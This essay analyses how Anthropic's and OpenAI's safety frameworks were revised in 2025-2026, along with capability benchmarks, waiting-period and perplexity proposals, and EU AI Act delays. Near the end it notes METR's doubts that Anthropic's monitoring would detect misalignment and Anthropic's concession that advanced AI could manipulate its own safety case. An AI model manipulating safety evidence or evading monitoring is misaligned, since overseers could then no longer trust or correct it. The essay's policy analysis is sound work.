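Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The original 2023 policy included a promise to pause if those safeguards were not ready. Anthropic has since changed the policy several times.

| Date | Main changes | Direction |
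|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full assessments every six months instead of three; a new threshold for AI research | Mixed |
| March 2025 | No more promise to have the next safety level's tests ready in advance | Looser |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | Company plans separated from industry recommendations; regular Risk Reports begin | Looser on safeguards, stricter on disclosure |
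| April 2026 | The trust can request outside reviews | Stricter |
| July 2026 | Research threshold excludes cases where overall progress is steady; Anthropic must disclose redactions | Mixed |

Two of the changes that loosened the policy came when a threshold was close. Anthropic narrowed the security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. It explained that misuse by many users was a more likely danger than theft by a few employees. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its AI research threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgment than it would like. It replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

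A rewrite of that size must have begun well before 10 February, so the second coincidence is weak evidence about motive. Anthropic's stated reason is that if a careful developer stops alone, careless ones may set the pace. This argument is serious, but anyone could have made it in 2023, and it became decisive only once stopping was a real possibility.

Under its current policy, Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if all competitors with such a model, or soon to have one, have strong safeguards and Anthropic has fallen behind those competitors. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. That is the most likely case, since American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November.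 Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but outsiders can't hold it to that.

OpenAI's framework changed in a similar direction. Fortune reported that before April 2025 the company had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk". Now it can release a model rated High if safeguards sufficiently reduce the danger. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old rating already took safeguards into account. But *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Three months later, OpenAI treated a model as High in biology for the first time.

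OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, which did not meet its new criteria. According to The Decoder, these require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the decision unconvincing because the old top threshold had described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their beliefs. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading from the same period, welcomes the new attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But it says the framework rarely specifies how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, which in the critic's view leaves "not much of a commitment". OpenAI did restrict its Astra model under the framework in the summer of 2026.

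### A jump between two autumn releases

Thresholds require a company to test each important new model, and 2026 results from the Remote Labor Index show why a yearly check is not enough. The index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. It measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

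| Best result | Score |
|---|---|
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, autumn 2026 | About 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

The last two scores come from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2, which also gives about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About half of the gain since October 2025 is the difference between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released only weeks earlier. An annual check in October 2026 would have recorded 21% and been badly out of date a month later.

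In Feng's five-level autonomy scheme, an agent that completes a project alone and delivers it for inspection has the same level whether clients would accept 2.5% of its work or 41.3%. Yet the rise from the lower rate to the higher has changed its employer's situation a great deal, because a manager who used to reject nearly everything now has to find the faults in work that is often good.

Part of the jump may come from how the index is scored. A project passes only if all of it is acceptable. In a project with ten parts, for example, an agent would have to get all ten right. A modest improvement in each part can therefore have a large effect on the index.

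| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 69% | 2.4% |
| 85.5% | 21% |
| 91.5% | 41% |

In these invented figures, the agent improved by only six percentage points per part between the autumn models. But clients pay for whole projects, so the jump in the right-hand column would be what affected freelancers.

### Evidence of steadier progress

Other measures rose more evenly. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its internal index of AI capability had climbed steadily and that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind attributed one model's above-trend score to extra computing power and investment.

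DeepMind's account became less clear the following month. Its chief technologist, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. This and the earlier account could both be true if AI's help had replaced other sources of progress that were running out. Anthropic's July revision addresses this case: a steady trend would not count as "dramatic acceleration" even if AI was doing most of the work.

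Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. The previous record was 169, and the record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Fable 5.2 was about four months' normal progress ahead of the previous best model. On freelance work, however, it nearly doubled the previous best score. An average over many tests is useful for forecasting, but it smooths out the jumps in particular skills that safeguards have to match.

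### A minimum wait

By late 2026 some AI companies were also proposing limits on how fast they moved from one model to the next. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in capability so that work on risk could keep up. In the essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's Pachocki argued for safety thresholds shared by all the leading developers.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) followed with legislative proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He named five principles: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government power over the general pace. He rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

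The speed limit is a mandatory waiting period between training a new frontier model and using it to improve the next one. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for legislation, but that Anthropic adopted only 14. He said the company might lengthen its own period later.

A minimum wait limits how fast a company can move, whereas a target date gives it a reason to hurry. OpenAI will be late if its automated researcher arrives after March 2028, but a company that has promised to wait at least 60 days can take 200 without breaking that promise.

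The wait has the most effect if AI begins to speed up its own development. Suppose each model halves the time needed to build the next, starting from 160 days. The table shows how many days some of the first six models would take, including a wait before each.

| Model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 160 | 174 | 220 |
| Third | 40 | 54 | 100 |
| Sixth | 5 | 19 | 65 |
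| All six | 315 | 399 | 675 |

A 14-day wait adds only 9% to the time needed to produce the first model but almost quadruples the time for the sixth. With a 60-day wait, no company could produce more than about six models a year, however good its AI became at research. These figures overstate the delay somewhat, because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait.

A 14-day waiting period is short for the checks that should happen during it. Anthropic gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a Risk Report and itself 30 days to publish an analysis of an unusually risky internal model. After a 14-day wait, a new model could therefore spend two weeks helping to build its successor before that analysis was due.

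Once a waiting period ends, the company may use the model whatever the tests have found, unless another rule prevents it. Staff might even treat day 15 as a launch date. A law could avoid this by requiring both a minimum wait and confirmation from evaluators that they have finished and found nothing serious.

Anthropic came closer to this combination with a separate decision to delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. No security incident had forced the delay. Anthropic said it would wait longer if the work was not good enough by January, so the new date depends on evidence that only Anthropic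 will judge.

### Limits based on prediction

OpenAI wanted limits on the models themselves. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise that limit only after showing adequate safeguards (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A week earlier, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki had suggested using a measure called perplexity.

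Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The model reads a passage and gives a probability, p, to each token that actually comes next:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in eight, its perplexity falls to 8. A perplexity limit is therefore a floor that developers would agree not to go below until they reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

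The measure has two advantages over levels of autonomy. It is continuous, so it shows large gains even when a model stays within the same level. A company can also calculate it before the later stages of training teach the model to act as an agent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called it a good candidate for one such metric. He also quoted a METR researcher who preferred it to limits on computing power, because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently.

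Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agreed that perplexity is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he argued that a perplexity limit would be easy to game and would miss much of what makes models capable. In particular, it would not account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, so it would push companies to do more of that instead.

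Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue despite the limit. Open-weight models with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that this is far from certain, and companies that could improve only through later training would presumably put much more effort into it.

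Halving the speed would still be very useful to people building safeguards. But perplexity can't serve as the only gate, because a model could become dangerously good at hacking without any change in its perplexity.

### Who benefits from a slower race

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The term describes an industry shaping its regulation for its own benefit. A large company can afford auditors and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up, and a company that is ahead gains if the law slows its competitors.

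In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had raised a related worry in September, though he wants more regulation. He asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Amodei was calling for restraint while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A rule can serve both the public and the firm that proposes it, so the firm's interest doesn't settle whether the rule is good.

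A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier would mainly restrict the leading developers, including Anthropic. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Both positions count against the suspicion that Anthropic is seeking easy treatment. That suspicion is more reasonable when it comes to who judges compliance, since Anthropic and OpenAI currently judge their own.

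Other critics think the plan is too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary and would pause AI research now to help negotiate one. He thinks a 14-day wait is a step in the right direction but leaves most of the danger in place. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts that careful work will make AI turn out well but does not argue for it.

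### When the evidence is weak

All these gates depend on someone being able to tell whether a model is safe. In October 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed a report in which Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

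METR was reassured mainly by the limits of what the models could do, and much less by Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reassurance weakens with each jump in capability. Fable 5.2 came out three weeks after the review and scored nearly twice as high as its predecessor on an index of freelance work. The index does not measure sabotage, but the increase suggests that a safety argument based on what models cannot do can quickly become outdated.

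METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, and these suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied. This is good evidence that outside review is useful, and Anthropic deserves some credit for letting a reviewer see and criticise the material.

A threshold framework can fail even if everyone follows it, because if the tests can't detect the danger, the company will conclude in good faith that the model is below the threshold and proceed. Anthropic also acknowledges in its policy that at the research threshold, AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind the safety case and could manipulate it.

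### Deadlines for safeguards

Companies and governments can also set deadlines for safeguards, as EASA did for its guidance. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of security and alignment goals, partly to force itself to do work that competes with commercial priorities. In April 2026, it reported that it had met two of the goals, one of which was to launch several ambitious security projects. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will try not to weaken them merely because it can't meet them.

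A deadline can also make a safeguard worse. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months, and the company found that staff were prioritizing frequent tests over better ones. It once finished a round three days late because the team was improving its methods. The company then adopted a six-month interval, which may have produced stronger evidence even though it looks like a loosening in the table above.

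The EU's AI Act sets the most important deadlines for safeguards. It requires providers of "high-risk" AI to manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and security. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is used for, so an agent that ranks job applicants can qualify at any level of autonomy.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the obligations because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, due that April, were not ready. The obligations would begin six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other support were available, and no later than set final dates. The European Parliament and the member states' governments preferred to start the obligations on those final dates, whether or not the standards were ready.

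| High-risk AI | Original date | Postponed date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Safety parts of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Fixed dates let companies plan and remove any incentive to delay the standards, but the original problem returns if the standards are late again. The Commission's version would have waited for the standards, up to a time limit. That would have suited the uncertainty better if an independent body had decided when the standards were ready.

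Delaying the AI Act's obligations is riskier than delaying EASA's guidance. Late aviation guidance mostly holds up approvals, whereas a company can keep selling software that ranks job applicants while the Act's obligations are on hold. Data protection and discrimination laws still apply, but they don't require the same testing and records.

The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the obligations begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have until 2030 to comply. A later start therefore exempts more systems and gives companies a reason to release products shortly before the date. A deadline for safeguards can thus create schedule pressure by itself. Lawmakers could reduce this pressure by setting a separate compliance date for older systems.
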